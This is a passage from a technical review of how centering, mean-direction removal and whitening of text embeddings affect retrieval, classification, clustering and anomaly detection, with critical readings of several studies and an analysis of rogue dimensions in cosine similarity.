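e − (e·m̂)m̂ ≈ ẽ + μ − ‖μ‖(μ̂ + ε⊥/‖μ‖) = ẽ − ε⊥

The algebra is right, but the sampling error in the estimated mean is too small for it to matter. The mean embedding of N independent sentences has an expected squared error of (1 − ‖μ‖²)/N. With 100,000 sentences and a mean of length 0.85, the typical error is 0.0017, while a centered embedding has a typical length of 0.53.

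Larger errors arise when the texts in a task have a different mean from the Wikipedia sentences. When Ren and colleagues put a classification instruction before every sentence, the length of multilingual-e5-large-instruct's mean embedding grew from 0.85 to 0.93 and its direction turned by 30 degrees. Subtracting the mean computed without the instruction from such texts would leave an error of about 0.19 along the true mean and 0.42 perpendicular to it. Mean-direction removal avoids only the smaller error, the one along the mean.

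In the audit, mean-direction removal gave better retrieval scores than centering for 35 of the 38 encoders. It gave better classification scores for 23, which could easily be due to chance. The retrieval differences are tiny for most encoders whose mean embedding is long, and largest for a few whose mean is short. For potion-multilingual-128M, whose mean has length 0.34, centering lowered retrieval scores (t = −8.90) and mean-direction removal raised them (t = 2.70).

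A likely reason is visible in the dot product of a query q and a document d. Before rescaling, and leaving out terms that are the same for every document, the two corrections give

centering: q·d − ‖m‖(m̂·d)
mean-direction removal: q·d − (q·m̂)(m̂·d)

Centering and mean-direction removal both penalize documents with a large component along the mean. Centering applies the same penalty for every query, whereas mean-direction removal scales it by the query's own component along the mean. The two formulas agree when the query's component equals that of the average Wikipedia sentence. When a short query has almost no such component, centering still subtracts the full mean and so overcorrects. This is probably more common in encoders whose mean vector is short, because individual texts differ more from the mean relative to its length.

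### Nine versions on five encoders

Ren and colleagues then compared eight corrections against uncorrected embeddings on five encoders. The table gives the average change in percentage points over 333 to 462 tasks. Every correction except the one marked "no rescaling" ends by rescaling the embeddings to length one.

| Correction | e5 (mean 0.85) | Snowflake (0.76) | bge (0.59) | nomic (0.59) | MiniLM (0.19) |
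|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centering | +0.59 | +0.40 | +0.22 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Centering, no rescaling | +0.07 | −0.14 | +0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Mean-direction removal | +0.62 | +0.69 | +0.23 | +0.08 | −0.05 |
| All-but-the-top, 1 component | +0.56 | +0.87 | +0.26 | +0.07 | −0.02 |
| All-but-the-top, 2 components | +0.71 | +0.92 | +0.10 | +0.06 | −0.03 |
| All-but-the-top, 3 components | +0.58 | +0.78 | +0.14 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
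| Random direction deleted | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Full whitening | −5.18 | −0.64 | −1.79 | −0.70 | −0.64 |

Removing the mean direction or the top centered component changed scores by −0.05 to +0.87 points, while removing a random direction barely changed them. Full whitening lowered every encoder's score. These averages probably underrepresent large document collections, because the table includes only tasks that every method completed and whitening often ran out of memory on the largest ones.

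Mean-direction removal and all-but-the-top with one component differ by at most 0.18 points, even though the mean and the top centered component are nearly perpendicular in three of the five encoders. Ren and colleagues suggest that most of the gain comes from removing the offset, which both methods do because all-but-the-top centers the embeddings before deleting a component. The first row of the table supports this explanation, since centering deletes no direction and still does about as well as the other two methods on e5, bge and nomic.

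Snowflake is the exception. Deleting its mean direction adds 0.29 points to the gain from centering, and deleting its top component adds 0.47. These two directions also overlap more in Snowflake than in any other encoder tested. The top component therefore seems to hurt performance even after centering, and deleting the mean direction also removes part of that component.

### Why centering needs rescaling

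Centering without rescaling has almost no effect, which Ren and colleagues take as evidence that not every form of centering helps. But rescaling doesn't affect cosines, so both versions of centering must get the same score on any task that compares texts by cosine. The whole difference between them, 0.52 points on e5, must come from tasks that use the embeddings in some other way.

Ren and colleagues don't describe how each task is scored, but the classification tasks are the obvious candidates, since they train a classifier on the embeddings. If the classifier is a logistic regression that penalizes large weights, as is the default in common software, its constant term absorbs any shift, so centering alone changes nothing. But centered e5 vectors have a typical length of 0.53, so rescaling them to length one multiplies them by about 1.9. The classifier can then make the same predictions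 with weights 1.9 times smaller, which is equivalent to weakening the penalty by a factor of 3.6.

This would explain several results. The longer the mean, the more rescaling enlarges the centered vectors, from a factor of 1.02 for MiniLM to 1.9 for e5, and the larger the classification gain. All the methods that remove the offset enlarge the vectors by similar amounts, whichever direction they delete, while deleting a random direction barely changes the lengths. If this is right, part of the classification gain is unrelated to the angles between texts, and users could get it by tuning the penalty. Multiplying the centered vectors by a constant would test this, but Ren and colleagues don't report that control. Retrieval tasks that rank by dot product instead of cosine could also contribute to the difference.

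### When another measure beats cosine

One can also change the similarity measure and leave the embeddings uncorrected. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 similarity measures on seven datasets of sentence pairs, using 19 encoders that ranged from small sentence encoders to language models with seven billion parameters. The paper scored each measure by its rank correlation with human ratings or labels.

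In nine of the encoders, a single coordinate held more than 1% of the variance. On these, cosine similarity averaged 0.324, and the best alternative for each encoder and dataset added 0.055. Choosing the best of several measures inflates the gain, but rank correlation alone added 0.053. It compares the coordinates' ranks within each vector, so an enormous coordinate counts only as the largest. Measures that sum absolute differences, which limit the influence of large coordinates, also beat cosine. On the ten encoders with more evenly spread variance, cosine averaged 0.602 and the best alternative added 0.001.

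The share of variance in the top coordinate had a linear correlation of 0.95 with the gain from switching measures, or 0.91 without the extreme case of GPT-2. For the average cosine between random pairs, the correlation was only 0.69. An offset is therefore a poorer guide than a dominant direction. E5-large, for example, has an average cosine of 0.70, but its top coordinate holds just 0.2% of the variance, and switching measures doesn't help. Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model, has a lower average cosine of 0.57, but one coordinate holds 15% of its variance, and the best alternative adds 0.067.

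Parupudi also deleted the top ten principal directions. On the nine encoders with concentrated variance, this raised cosine's score from 0.324 to 0.417 and shrank the other measures' advantage over cosine by 87%. Deleting ten random directions shrank it by only 10%. On the other ten encoders, deleting the top directions lowered cosine's score by 0.014, so those directions contained useful information. The deletion test is stronger evidence than the correlation, although deleting a direction also removes everything else it encodes.

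The claim that geometry matters and training doesn't is less certain, because the models in this sample that were trained for cosine comparison are nearly the same ones whose variance is more evenly spread. Parupudi relies on two exceptions: other measures help E5-Mistral, which has concentrated variance despite that training, but not multilingual BERT, which has more evenly spread variance without it. A better measure also doesn't replace training. On the STS Benchmark, the nine encoders average about 0.57 with the best alternatives, while plain cosine scores 0.86 on the other ten.

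### Retrieval studies in which whitening helped

Whitening lowered scores in the audit but produced large gains in other recent work. Diera and colleagues used softened ZCA whitening to find code that matches a comment. They measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the position of the right answer, so a perfect score is 1. The table gives results for six programming languages, using the best softening constant ε for each encoder.

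| Encoder | Contrastive training on matching pairs | Score before | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | No | 0.000 to 0.006 | 0.102 to 0.250 |
| Code Llama | No | 0.009 to 0.047 | 0.227 to 0.476 |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | Yes | 0.248 to 0.619 | 0.042 to 0.075 |
| CodeT5+ | Yes | 0.537 to 0.757 | 0.000 to 0.007 |

Before correction, the first two encoders were almost useless for search. On a seventh test set, with 1,070 R pairs, random guessing would score 0.007 and CodeBERT scored 0.011. A shared offset can cause this kind of failure. If all comments have nearly the same vector, searching with any of them returns the code snippets in nearly the same order, which can be right for only a few comments. Diera and colleagues whitened comments and code separately, which also subtracts a separate mean from each. They report no results for centering alone, so we don't know how much of the gain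 comes from evening out the variances.

Without softening (ε = 0), whitening still greatly improved CodeBERT and Code Llama, but it lowered the scores of the two contrastively trained encoders on most datasets. For fine-tuned CodeBERT, an ε of 0.0001 turned the loss into a gain. The softened embeddings still had IsoScores above 0.99, so nearly all directions had equal variance. The damage at ε = 0 therefore probably came from a few directions with extremely low variance. The gains in the table are somewhat inflated because Diera and colleagues fitted the whitening to the test texts and report the best ε for each encoder.

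Correction also did not make up for training on the six languages, where corrected Code Llama still scored below uncorrected CodeT5+. On R, however, correction raised Code Llama's score from 0.024 to 0.361, while corrected CodeT5+ scored only 0.080.

Mikkelsen's *Effects of Model Choice, Corpus Context, and Post Hoc Correction* (2026) reports a similar split in searches of medical documents. The study covers 13 configurations of 11 models and three collections of 100 documents, with one correct document per query. ZCA whitening lowered the mean reciprocal rank of six dedicated retrieval encoders by 0.021 to 0.051, from starting scores of 0.798 or higher. It raised the scores of the other seven configurations by 0.066 to 0.304, from starting scores of 0.663 or lower.

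Mikkelsen calls these groups retrieval-trained and non-retrieval-trained, but assigns each encoder by whether whitening raises or lowers its score, so one group gains and the other loses by definition. E5-Mistral, a retrieval encoder, gained the most, from 0.318 to 0.622, so Mikkelsen put it in the "non-retrieval-trained" group. Its low starting score may reflect a poor setup, because the model scored 0.663 without any correction when Mikkelsen left out its instruction and averaged its token vectors.

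The small collections are a bigger problem. Mikkelsen fitted each whitening matrix to 80 documents, although the embeddings have 768 to 4,096 coordinates. Most directions therefore have no variance in the sample, and whitening multiplies them by 1/√ε, or about 316 for ε = 0.00001. For BERT, it multiplies a direction with average variance among the 80 documents by only about 32.

This arrangement favors the right answers. Mikkelsen searched for the 20 documents left out of the fitting, but ranked them together with the 80 fitted ones. The fitted documents have no component in the empty directions, whereas the queries and the 20 held-out documents do. Similarity in those greatly enlarged directions can therefore raise the scores of only the 20 held-out documents, which always include the right answer, so the other 80 are weaker competitors than they should be.

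The bias can't account for everything, since most of the weaker encoders also improved when Mikkelsen fitted the whitening to all 100 documents. All whitened documents are then equally dissimilar, as the earlier proof shows, but a search can still work. With a negligible ε, the cosine ranking is the same as the following procedure:

1. Center the query and the documents with the documents' mean.
2. Find the weighted sum of documents that comes closest to the query, using the smallest weights that achieve this.
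3. Rank the documents by their weights.

A document gets a high weight for features it shares with the query but not with the other documents. This is useful when exactly one document is correct, but less useful when several near-duplicates are correct.

The results also depend heavily on ε. Across values from 0.0000001 to 0.01, the effect of whitening on a single encoder varied by up to 0.75, and for several encoders it changed sign. Mikkelsen says larger collections should remove this dependence, but the study's larger tests, on 400 and 500 documents, did not include whitening. BM25, a standard keyword-ranking formula, scored 0.87, 0.92 and 0.96 on the three collections. Its average is higher than any encoder's in the study, with or without whitening.

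Older results show a less clear split. Jung, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Isotropic Representation Can Improve Dense Retrieval*, fine-tuned BERT for search as RepBERT, which compares one vector per text, and as ColBERT, which compares token vectors. Both reorder a list of candidate documents. The table gives their scores on the retrieval measure NDCG@10 before and after whitening. For RepBERT, the whitened score is the better of two results, one from whitening the token vectors and the other from whitening the finished text vector.

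| Collection | ColBERT before | ColBERT after | RepBERT before | RepBERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 0.590 | 0.630 | 0.330 | 0.406 |
| Robust04 | 0.402 | 0.423 | 0.344 | 0.373 |
| ClueWeb09b | 0.288 | 0.301 | 0.193 | 0.237 |

Glow normalizing flows gave broadly similar results, while the simpler NICE flow lowered two of RepBERT's scores. Jung and colleagues fitted all corrections to the retrieval training data. When they trained ColBERT and fitted the corrections on MS MARCO, then tested on Robust04, whitening raised the score from 0.343 to 0.412 and Glow raised it to 0.429. Both scores are higher than the 0.402 of an uncorrected ColBERT trained on Robust04 itself.

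### Why whitening helps some encoders and harms others

The encoder's training is the best supported explanation. Diera and colleagues and Mikkelsen each applied one procedure to the same texts and got opposite results for different encoders, so the fitting text can't explain those differences. Gupta, Singaravadivelan and Wang (2025) made another such comparison in *Hierarchical Semantic Retrieval with Cobweb*. They searched 10,000 questions for duplicates and counted how often the right one was among the top five results. Whitening barely changed the scores of a RoBERTa and a T5 model trained for sentence similarity, which went from 86.8% to 86.7% and from 84.9% to 84.7%. GPT-2, which had no such training, rose from 0% to 19.9%.

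Training a model to compare texts gives more variance to differences that separate relevant texts from irrelevant ones. Whitening makes the variances equal, which does little harm if they never reflected relevance. All 38 encoders in the audit come from a leaderboard for embedding models, so the losses it found don't conflict with the gains for BERT, GPT-2 or Code Llama, which weren't trained to compare texts.

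The results of Jung and colleagues fit this account only if the amount of training matters. Their two encoders were trained on little search data, with 7,500 examples for Robust04, 4,500 for ClueWeb09b and 372,000 for MS MARCO, in batches of 16. RepBERT, the weaker encoder, gained more from whitening on all three collections. A low score before correction may therefore be a better sign that whitening will help than whether the encoder was trained for retrieval.

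The strength of whitening matters too. Softening it slightly reversed the loss for fine-tuned CodeBERT. Gupta and colleagues kept only the strongest components, which held 96% of the variance, so they never enlarged the weakest ones. They also applied independent component analysis, but after whitening this only rotates the vectors and leaves their dot products unchanged. In the audit, Ren and colleagues kept every component and tested only one ε, 0.000001. They advise only against untuned full whitening as a default. The dedicated retrieval encoders in Mikkelsen's study lost performance at every ε, so softening may not always be enough.

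The fitting text is the least certain factor. Ren and colleagues used English Wikipedia for every task, whereas the other studies fitted whitening to texts from the task or to similar ones. This mismatch could explain why multilingual-e5-large-instruct lost 5.18 points, far more than the rest. Embeddings of English text barely vary along the directions that separate one language from another, so whitening would enlarge those directions greatly and let them dominate comparisons in a multilingual task. The ColBERT result on Robust04 shows that whitening can still work on a collection it wasn't fitted to, but both collections were in English. Refitting the e5 whitening on text from all the benchmark's languages, at several values of ε, would show how much of the model's loss comes from the fitting text and how much from the strength of the correction.

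## Why strong correction can damage clusters and classifiers

Whitening lowered the scores of many encoders trained for similarity. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, give a general reason to expect harm. They argue that embeddings can't be isotropic and also form tight clusters, and that linear classifiers need such clusters. The first claim is right in the usual case of few classes and many coordinates, but not in general. The second is mostly wrong, and the losses researchers have measured in classification need another explanation.

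### The claimed conflict

The silhouette score measures how well labels match clusters in the data. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points with its label, and b its average distance to the points of the nearest other label. The point's silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score for a dataset is the average over its points. A point with a = 1 and b = 5 has a silhouette of 0.8. A point as far from its own group as from the next one has a silhouette of 0.

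Mickus and colleagues replace the silhouette with a simpler quantity to maximize:

O = Σ ±‖x − y‖²

The sum runs over all pairs of points, with a minus sign if the two share a label and a plus sign if they don't. They then look for a matching expression for isotropy. IsoScore compares V, the list of variances λ₁ to λ_d, with a list of ones, and it is highest when the cosine between the two lists is 1:

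cos(1, V) = Σλᵢ / (√d · ‖V‖)

The variance along a direction is half the average squared difference between two random points, so the numerator is proportional to the sum of ‖x − y‖² over all pairs. Mickus and colleagues drop the denominator and conclude that isotropy requires maximizing every distance, including within-cluster distances, which must be small for a high silhouette score. An embedding could then meet both goals only if no two points shared a label.

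For linear classification, they start from the dot product between an embedding x and the vector c of its correct label, which equals (‖x‖² + ‖c‖² − ‖x − c‖²)/2. Moving x closer to c is one way to raise this product. They infer that each class should ideally collapse to a single point, so classification would also conflict with isotropy.

### A triangle as a counterexample

Mickus and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore IsoScore's denominator, but the denominator makes IsoScore measure shape instead of size. Doubling every embedding quadruples the numerator but leaves IsoScore unchanged. Stretching a round cloud of embeddings tenfold along one axis also increases the numerator, but it lowers IsoScore. Isotropy therefore requires equal variance in every direction, not large distances.

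The simplified silhouette also has a problem, because maximizing O usually favors loose clusters. Suppose a class with m of the n points spreads out around the same mean, so that its variance grows by s. The distances within the class lower O by m²s, but the distances to all other points raise it by m(n − m)s. The net change is m(n − 2m)s, which is positive unless the class holds at least half the points. The original silhouette avoids this problem because it compares average distances.

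A counterexample to the general claim needs only a triangle. It does not come from a published paper, but it is easy to check. Put three tight clusters of equal size at

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

Both coordinates have variance 0.5 and their covariance is 0, so IsoScore is 1. The silhouette also approaches 1 as the clusters get tighter. Round spread within each cluster adds the same variance in both directions, so IsoScore stays at 1.

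The same construction works in d dimensions with d + 1 clusters at the corners of a regular simplex, which generalizes the equilateral triangle (in three dimensions, it is a tetrahedron). This follows from the earlier proof about small samples. Whitening turns any d + 1 independent points into the corners of a regular simplex, and whitened points are perfectly isotropic, so the corners are too.

With fewer classes, tight clusters do limit isotropy. The means of K classes span at most K − 1 directions. If the clusters are perfectly tight, the other directions have no variance, and IsoScore can't exceed (K − 2)/(d − 1). This limit is 0 for two classes, and 0.016 for 14 classes with 768 coordinates. Mickus and colleagues' conclusion usually holds, but the reason is that most labeled datasets have far fewer classes than an encoder has coordinates.

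Full whitening also limits how distinct looser clusters can be. It gives every direction a variance of 1, so the total variance is d, and differences between the means of K classes can account for at most K − 1 of it. For example, if two equally sized classes in 768 coordinates differ along only one direction, with one class at +1 and the other at −1, the average squared distance after whitening is 1,534 between texts of the same class and 1,538 between texts of different classes. A linear classifier could still separate the classes without error, but a distance-based method could barely distinguish them.

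### Experiments on training data

To test their argument, Mickus and colleagues attached a linear classifier to finished embeddings, then trained the classifier and the embeddings together for 1,000 steps without changing the encoder. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the silhouette score and IsoScore during training.

| Task | Items | Embeddings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative reviews | 10,662 | Sentences | −0.808 |
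| Whether one sentence implies another | 9,842 | Sentence pairs | −0.878 |
| Parts of speech | 11,462 | word2vec | −0.947 |
| Semantic categories from WordNet | 2,275 | word2vec | −0.978 |

In all four, the silhouette rose while IsoScore fell. Repeating the experiment with three sentence encoders on eight tasks from the GLUE benchmark gave correlations from −0.84 to −0.94.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because both scores change steadily during training, and any two quantities that drift in opposite directions will be strongly correlated. The experiments also cover only the training data. A new text would have no adjusted embedding, so the experiments can't show whether the tighter clusters help to classify it.

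The first two tasks and all the GLUE tasks have only two or three classes, so tight clusters had to lower IsoScore. The training method also tends to lower it. With two classes, the gradient for every embedding is a multiple of the difference between the two label vectors, so plain gradient descent would stretch the cloud in that direction. Mickus and colleagues used Adam, which changes the direction somewhat. A task with more classes than coordinates would have properly tested the general claim.

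Encoders that accept written instructions provide better evidence. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, passed the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts through five encoders and changed only the instruction. All five had lower IsoScores with classification or clustering instructions than with sentence similarity instructions. For gte-Qwen2, which has 3,584 coordinates, the average IsoScore was 0.005 for classification and 0.078 for similarity. By the formula for k equally used directions, these scores correspond to about 20 and 280 directions.

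Classification needed few coordinates. Using only its first two, gte-Qwen2 scored 76.34, slightly more than the 75.69 E5-large scored with all 1,024. Whitening such embeddings would enlarge thousands of directions that the task barely uses, though Tsukagoshi and Sasano did not try whitening them.

Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, varied isotropy while fine-tuning three language models on nine tasks. Lowering it tended to improve performance, and raising it hurt performance in nearly every case. Because they changed isotropy directly, this is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the whole model could adapt to the change during fine-tuning, which it can't do when a correction is applied after training.

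*Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) traces anisotropy to the classes themselves. Its invoice embeddings are anisotropic overall but almost perfectly isotropic once each class's mean is subtracted. Subtracting k-means cluster means works about equally well. However, if isotropy here means a low average cosine, centering each class is enough to produce this result.

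### Why linear classifiers can undo a correction

A linear classifier gives each label a score w·x + b, with its own weights w and constant b, and picks the label with the highest score. Centering, standardization and full whitening all have the form z = A(x − μ). If A is invertible, any classifier for the original embeddings has an exact counterpart for the corrected ones. Set

w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw and b′ = b + w·μ

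Then

w′·z + b′ = wᵀA⁻¹A(x − μ) + b + w·μ = w·x + b

The same step works in reverse, so correction leaves the set of possible classifiers unchanged. If training minimizes an error that depends only on the scores, and only one set of scores achieves the minimum, the predictions are the same before and after correction, however tight the clusters are. Any measured gain or loss must therefore come from something that breaks these conditions.

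One way whitening can damage a classifier is by changing the effect of a penalty on large weights. On centered embeddings, the usual penalty is Σwᵢ² in terms of the principal components. After whitening, the penalty ‖w′‖² equals wᵀΣw, or Σλᵢwᵢ². For a direction to contribute one unit of variance to the score on centered embeddings, the penalty is 1/9 if the direction has variance 9 and 1 if it has variance 1. After whitening, the penalty is 1 in both cases. It therefore no longer favors high-variance directions, which helps if the low-variance ones predict the labels and hurts if they are mostly noise.

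Stopping training early has a similar effect, as Wadia and colleagues show for squared error. Starting from zero, gradient descent with very small steps brings the weight on component i, which has variance λᵢ, to a fraction 1 − exp(−λᵢt) of its final value after time t. At t = 0.2, the weight on a component with variance 9 has reached 83% of its final value, while the weight on one with variance 1 has reached only 18%. Whitening makes all the weights approach their final values at the same rate, so stopping early no longer holds back the low-variance components.

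In their image-classification experiments, a small neural network trained on whitened data remained 20% behind one trained on the original data, even with about ten times as many examples as features. Large samples reduce the loss of information described earlier, but this result suggests they do not necessarily remove the damage to training.

When coordinates outnumber training texts, many sets of classifier weights usually fit the training labels perfectly. The optimizer then determines which set the classifier learns, and whitening changes the result.

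Some corrections have no invertible A. All-but-the-top and shortened whitening delete directions, and if either deletes the animal coordinate in the opening example, no classifier can tell an elephant from a truck. Rescaling to length one is not linear, and it makes (1, 0) and (3, 0) identical. It can also help by weakening the effective penalty, which may be why removing the mean direction slightly improved classification in the audit of 38 encoders. Mu and Viswanath's small gains with all-but-the-top came from more complex networks, so this proof doesn't cover them.

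### Losses in classification

*Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu, 2024) tested full whitening with eight models on seven classification datasets. With the main classifier, a linear one trained with the RMSprop optimizer, accuracy fell in 55 of 56 comparisons. The paper's table shows a rise of 0.14 points for one model on TREC, a set of questions sorted by type, although its text reports no exceptions.

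Average accuracy fell by 2.5 to 4.1 percentage points for the four models with 768 coordinates, 7.2 for an OpenAI model with 1,536, and 13.9 to 15.2 for three LLaMA models with 4,096. LLaMA 2's IsoScore rose from near 0 to near 1, while its average accuracy dropped from 81.39% to 66.40%.

Forooghi and colleagues point out that the loss grows with the number of coordinates, and their results suggest that the number of texts matters too. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for three of the models.

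| Dataset | Texts | BERT (768 coordinates) | OpenAI (1,536) | LLaMA (4,096) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 10,664 | −2.17 | −4.96 | −11.18 |
| MPQA | 10,608 | −2.19 | −4.45 | −10.45 |
| SUBJ | 10,002 | −1.96 | −3.43 | −9.88 |
| SST-F | 8,544 | −4.30 | −10.77 | −11.61 |
| TREC | 5,956 | −3.04 | −7.40 | −29.45 |
| CR | 3,777 | −3.96 | −9.89 | −29.56 |
| MRPC | 1,513 | −5.19 | −9.20 | −5.14 |

LLaMA loses about 10 to 12 points on the four largest datasets and almost 30 on TREC and CR. On MRPC, which tests paraphrase recognition, it falls only from 71.95% to 66.81%. About two-thirds of the MRPC pairs are paraphrases, so always giving that answer scores roughly 67%. The loss is small because LLaMA's original score was already close to that baseline.

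The CR dataset has fewer texts than LLaMA's embeddings have coordinates. If Forooghi and colleagues fitted the whitening to the whole dataset, as their algorithm implies, every pair of whitened embeddings would be equally dissimilar. Wadia and colleagues prove that a classifier trained by ordinary gradient descent on some of those embeddings can learn nothing about the rest. The proof does not cover RMSprop, which adjusts each coordinate separately, and this may be why a fine-tuned LLaMA model still scored 72.26% on CR.

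So the largest losses probably come more from whitening with too few samples than from a conflict between isotropy and classification. Forooghi and colleagues could have tested this by reducing LLaMA's embeddings to a few hundred principal components before whitening. Instead, they tried five forms of whitening, which differ only by a rotation when done correctly, so their agreement adds little evidence. BERT's losses are harder to attribute to sample size, since MR has 14 texts per coordinate. The greater weight that whitening gives to weak directions is the likelier cause there.

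### Mixed results in clustering

Clustering algorithms have no labels to learn weights from, so evening out the variances can affect their results more. In *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?*, Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) clustered BERT and RoBERTa embeddings of five document collections with 3 to 14 topics each. They compared the original vectors with three ten-dimensional versions: the top ten principal components, the same components after whitening, and the output of UMAP, a nonlinear method designed to keep each text's nearest neighbors close.

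Keeping only ten components left cluster quality about the same, and whitening those ten components improved it. Both versions contain the same components, so the improvement comes from equalizing their variances. UMAP improved the clusters more than whitening did, although it usually made the embeddings less isotropic. In one example, the original vectors had an isotropy score of 0.5 and a clustering score of 0.20. One transformation raised these scores to 0.88 and 0.58, while another lowered isotropy to 0.13 and raised the clustering score to 0.73.

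Whitening works here, despite the case against it, because it is applied to only ten coordinates. After full whitening of BERT embeddings, differences between five topics can account for at most 4/768, or 0.5%, of the variance. With ten coordinates, the limit is 40%. With 14 topics in ten coordinates there is no limit, since 11 clusters are enough to fill ten dimensions evenly. Discarding the weak components first also keeps whitening from enlarging them.

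Across 80 combinations of model, layer, dataset and transformation, correlations between isotropy and clustering quality ranged from −0.15 to 0.07, and none was statistically significant. The study found no clear relationship in either direction, although Mickus and colleagues cite it as showing that high anisotropy yields good clusters.

This absence of a relationship is less informative because Ait-Saada and Nadif used measures that depend heavily on the offset: the average cosine and two measures based on the partition function. An offset can't affect standard k-means, which uses ordinary distances. They also found no relationship with spherical k-means, which groups vectors by cosine and is sensitive to an offset. But pooling datasets of different difficulty could hide a relationship.

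Whitening can also make clusters more equal in size without making them more meaningful. *Embeddings of Nation-Level Social Networks* (2026) uses it to get similarly sized clusters of people. Before whitening, fewer than 5% of the clusters held more than half of the people, and afterwards the sizes were nearly equal. Equal sizes are useful if the cluster numbers serve as input to another model, but an algorithm will also produce fairly equal clusters when it divides a round cloud of points that has no real clusters. The cosines between people before and after whitening had a correlation of 0.70, so the relationships changed noticeably.

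### Gains in anomaly detection

Correction can help most with methods that use distances unchanged and look for points outside a single cloud. Anomaly detectors, for example, learn what normal texts look like and flag those that lie far from them. Fihey, Labeau and Mozharovskyi (2026), in *Enhancing Two Steps Textual Anomaly Detection through Anisotropy Mitigation*, applied standard detectors to finished embeddings, mostly on classification tasks recast as anomaly detection. A simple correction of the embeddings significantly improved detection. They also found that encoders trained for similarity have a geometry better suited to these detectors.

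Suppose normal texts vary around the origin with a standard deviation of 3 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. A text at (6, 0) is two standard deviations from the mean, which is not very unusual, while a text at (0, 4) is four away. Ordinary distance ranks the first text as more anomalous because its distance is 6 and the second's is 4. After whitening, the distances are 2 and 4, so the second text correctly ranks as more anomalous. A classifier could learn this adjustment from labeled examples, but a detector that sees only normal texts has to get it from their variances.

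Some detectors already whiten embeddings implicitly by using the Mahalanobis distance, √((x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)), which equals the Euclidean distance from the mean after whitening. Whitening the embeddings first does not help such a detector if it estimates μ and Σ from the same texts used for whitening.

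## Published findings about similarity that change after correction

Researchers have also used cosine similarity to study how much context changes a word's vector in a language model, which layers represent meaning best, and whether the model associates some groups of people with unpleasant words. If the embeddings have an offset or a dominant direction, such a study can reach a wrong conclusion about the model, and no benchmark score will reveal the error.

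### How one coordinate can dominate cosine similarity

Timkey and van Schijndel measured how much each coordinate contributes to cosine similarity. The cosine is a sum over coordinates, so it splits exactly into d parts. The part from coordinate i is

CCᵢ(u, v) = uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖‖v‖)

The average of CCᵢ over random pairs is the i-th coordinate's contribution to the average cosine. For independently drawn pairs, it equals the square of the i-th coordinate of μ, the mean of the vectors after rescaling to length one. This measure is therefore highest for the coordinates where the offset is largest.

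A second measure identifies the coordinates that determine which pairs look alike. It compares the cosines of many pairs before and after removing the coordinate that contributes most. The squared correlation r² is close to 1 if the remaining coordinates rank the pairs much the same, and close to 0 if the removed coordinate had determined nearly all of the ranking. The table gives results for 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. If all 768 coordinates contributed equally, each would contribute 0.13%.

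| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | r² after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 0.967 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 0.028 |

In word2vec and GloVe, no coordinate contributes more than 10.5% of the average cosine, and r² stays at 0.987 or higher. GPT-2 has several rogue dimensions, so removing one has little effect, but removing more lowers r² in its last layer to 0.232. It is unclear whether this took three coordinates or five, because the published values for three and five are identical in every layer of all four Transformers. One set was probably copied by mistake.

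The r² can be low even when the removed coordinate barely varied, because a large constant coordinate makes cosine depend on how long the rest of each vector is. Suppose every vector has the value 10 in one coordinate. Take two pairs whose remaining coordinates are at right angles, with length 1 in the first pair and 5 in the second. Their cosines are 100/101 = 0.99 and 100/125 = 0.80, although both would be 0 without the constant coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel expected a large, nearly constant coordinate to raise all cosines equally, so that only the other coordinates would determine the differences between pairs.

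Euclidean distance helps to tell a large mean from a large variance, because a constant coordinate cancels out of it. Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the test with distances, this time removing the coordinates with the most variance. In BERT's last layer, r² was 0.990 for distances but only 0.213 for cosines. No coordinate there has an exceptional variance, so the one that dominates cosine must do so mainly through its mean. In GPT-2's last layer, removing several coordinates lowered r² for distances to 0.333, so its rogue dimensions have a large variance as well. (The figures for RoBERTa and XLNet in the distance table exactly repeat those for cosine, so they are not usable.)

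To test whether the models use these coordinates, Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominate cosine barely changed the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. One possible reason for the mismatch is that adding the same amount to every token's score doesn't change the softmax output, so a huge coordinate has no effect if the output layer gives it the same weight for all tokens.

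Zeroing a rogue dimension often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary coordinate, so these dimensions are not useless in general. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2021) also cites experiments by Kovaleva and colleagues in which disabling such outliers notably harmed models. These results suggest that a coordinate's contribution to cosine similarity is a poor guide to its importance to the model.

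The values of the rogue dimensions often depend on position and punctuation, and they stand out for full stops and for the first token of an input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, two tokens in first position had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens in other positions. A study that compares words by cosine may therefore partly measure the words' positions in the input.

### Ethayarajh's conclusions about context

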